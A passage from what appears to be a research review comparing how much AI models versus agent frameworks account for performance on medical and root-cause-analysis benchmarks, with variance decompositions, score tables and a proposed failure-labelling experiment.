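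### Crossing models with frameworks

An experiment that runs every model in every framework can separate their effects. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this for 107 medical tasks, such as finding facts in long patient records and working through hospital web portals. They ran five open models in five frameworks, three times each, and split every score into

score = overall mean + model effect + framework effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

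The interaction is what remains of a pair's average after accounting for the model and framework separately. It is large if a framework suits some models much better than others.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* contains a similar grid for fault diagnosis. It compares a general coding agent (Claude Code for Sonnet, Codex for the other models) with two frameworks built for root cause analysis. One of these, RCA-Agent, is the OpenRCA agent that Kim and colleagues studied.

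| Model | General coding agent | RCA-Agent | mABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8% | 16.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3% | 14.9% | 2.5% |

Wang and colleagues' calculation also works for this grid and for the averages from Ríos-García and colleagues, but the resulting shares of the total variation are very different.

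| Comparison | Model | Framework | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues, 3 models, 2 similar frameworks | 77% | 5% | 18% | Not separated |
| *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, 4 models, 3 very different frameworks | 15% | 72% | 14% | Not separated |
| Wang and colleagues, 5 models, 5 frameworks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding. In the first two rows, the interaction includes random variation between runs.)

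How much the framework matters therefore depends on the frameworks being compared and the task. The framework matters more than the model when choosing between a coding agent and mABC, but less when choosing between two simple loops. Even within Wang and colleagues' study, the framework and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variation on long patient records, compared with 24% on average. The frameworks in that study differed mostly in how often they delivered an answer. On questions that every framework answered, their scores were usually within six points of each other.

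The 72% partly reflects how poorly RCA-Agent transfers to new data. It was built for OpenRCA and averaged 5.1% on the other benchmark in the grid. With DeepSeek-V4, it scored higher than the coding agent on OpenRCA (28.0% against 20.2%), and with GPT-5.5 it reached 31.8%. Kim and colleagues' best model had completely diagnosed 12.5% of cases. The two studies may have scored answers differently, but the framework does not seem to limit every model to the low scores that Kim and colleagues observed.

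The diagnostic grid suggests that stronger models lose more performance when a framework prevents them from investigating in their own way. GPT-5.5 lost 34 points when it moved from the coding agent to RCA-Agent, while DeepSeek-V4 lost five. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested general questions, Starace (2026) had registered in advance the prediction that frameworks would matter less as models improve.

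### Evidence from newer models

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest comparison with recent models. It compares eight frameworks on 90 incidents from eight public datasets, using GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Three of the frameworks prescribe none of the model's steps: an agent that queries the data, a single call that receives a package of evidence, and Codex. The other five are published diagnostic agents, which fix some or all of the steps in advance.

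The simple frameworks averaged 65% to 77% across the three models, and the published agents averaged 16% to 53%. Every simple framework beat every published agent on each model, though one of the leads was too small to be statistically significant. One published agent can only choose among the steps of built-in procedures. If the procedure it selects has no step for reading logs, the model never receives them, and better reasoning can't make up for the missing evidence. In one incident, the log showed refused connections to the inventory service, and GPT-6 Luna found the cause in a single call that included those lines.

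Scores also depended on the model. In the simple frameworks, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 60% to 71%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 74% to 87%. When Bi and colleagues ran some combinations of model and framework three times, a stronger model mainly made the agent more consistent between runs, whereas letting it investigate over several turns mainly increased what it could solve at its best.

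### An experiment that could settle it

These comparisons measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the model or the framework causes a particular failure. An experiment could test this by running several models in each of five frameworks: a plain loop, the loop with a hypothesis record, the loop with a backtracking rule, the loop with both, and the Controller–Executor arrangement. It would run each combination several times on the same incidents, with the same data and token limit. Labellers would mark failures in both correct and incorrect runs without knowing which model or framework produced them. They would count failures to backtrack only in runs where evidence contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so that a model doesn't seem better just because it needs to backtrack less often.

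The explanations predict different results. If Luo and colleagues are right, the record should reduce fabricated evidence and context drift in every model, and the rule should reduce failures to backtrack. If Kim and colleagues are right, misreading should be much rarer when the models run outside the Controller–Executor arrangement. If Ríos-García and colleagues are right, failure rates should vary mainly between models and little between frameworks. The answer could easily differ between types of failure, so each type would need its own decomposition.

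Much of the data needed to separate the model's effect from the framework's may already exist. Bi and colleagues ran eight frameworks with the same three models on 90 incidents, which makes at least 2,160 runs. Labelling runs on that scale is feasible, since Lu and colleagues labelled 1,368 for their second benchmark. The labels would show which failures recur with the same model across frameworks and which recur with the same framework across models, though they wouldn't isolate the effect of a hypothesis record.
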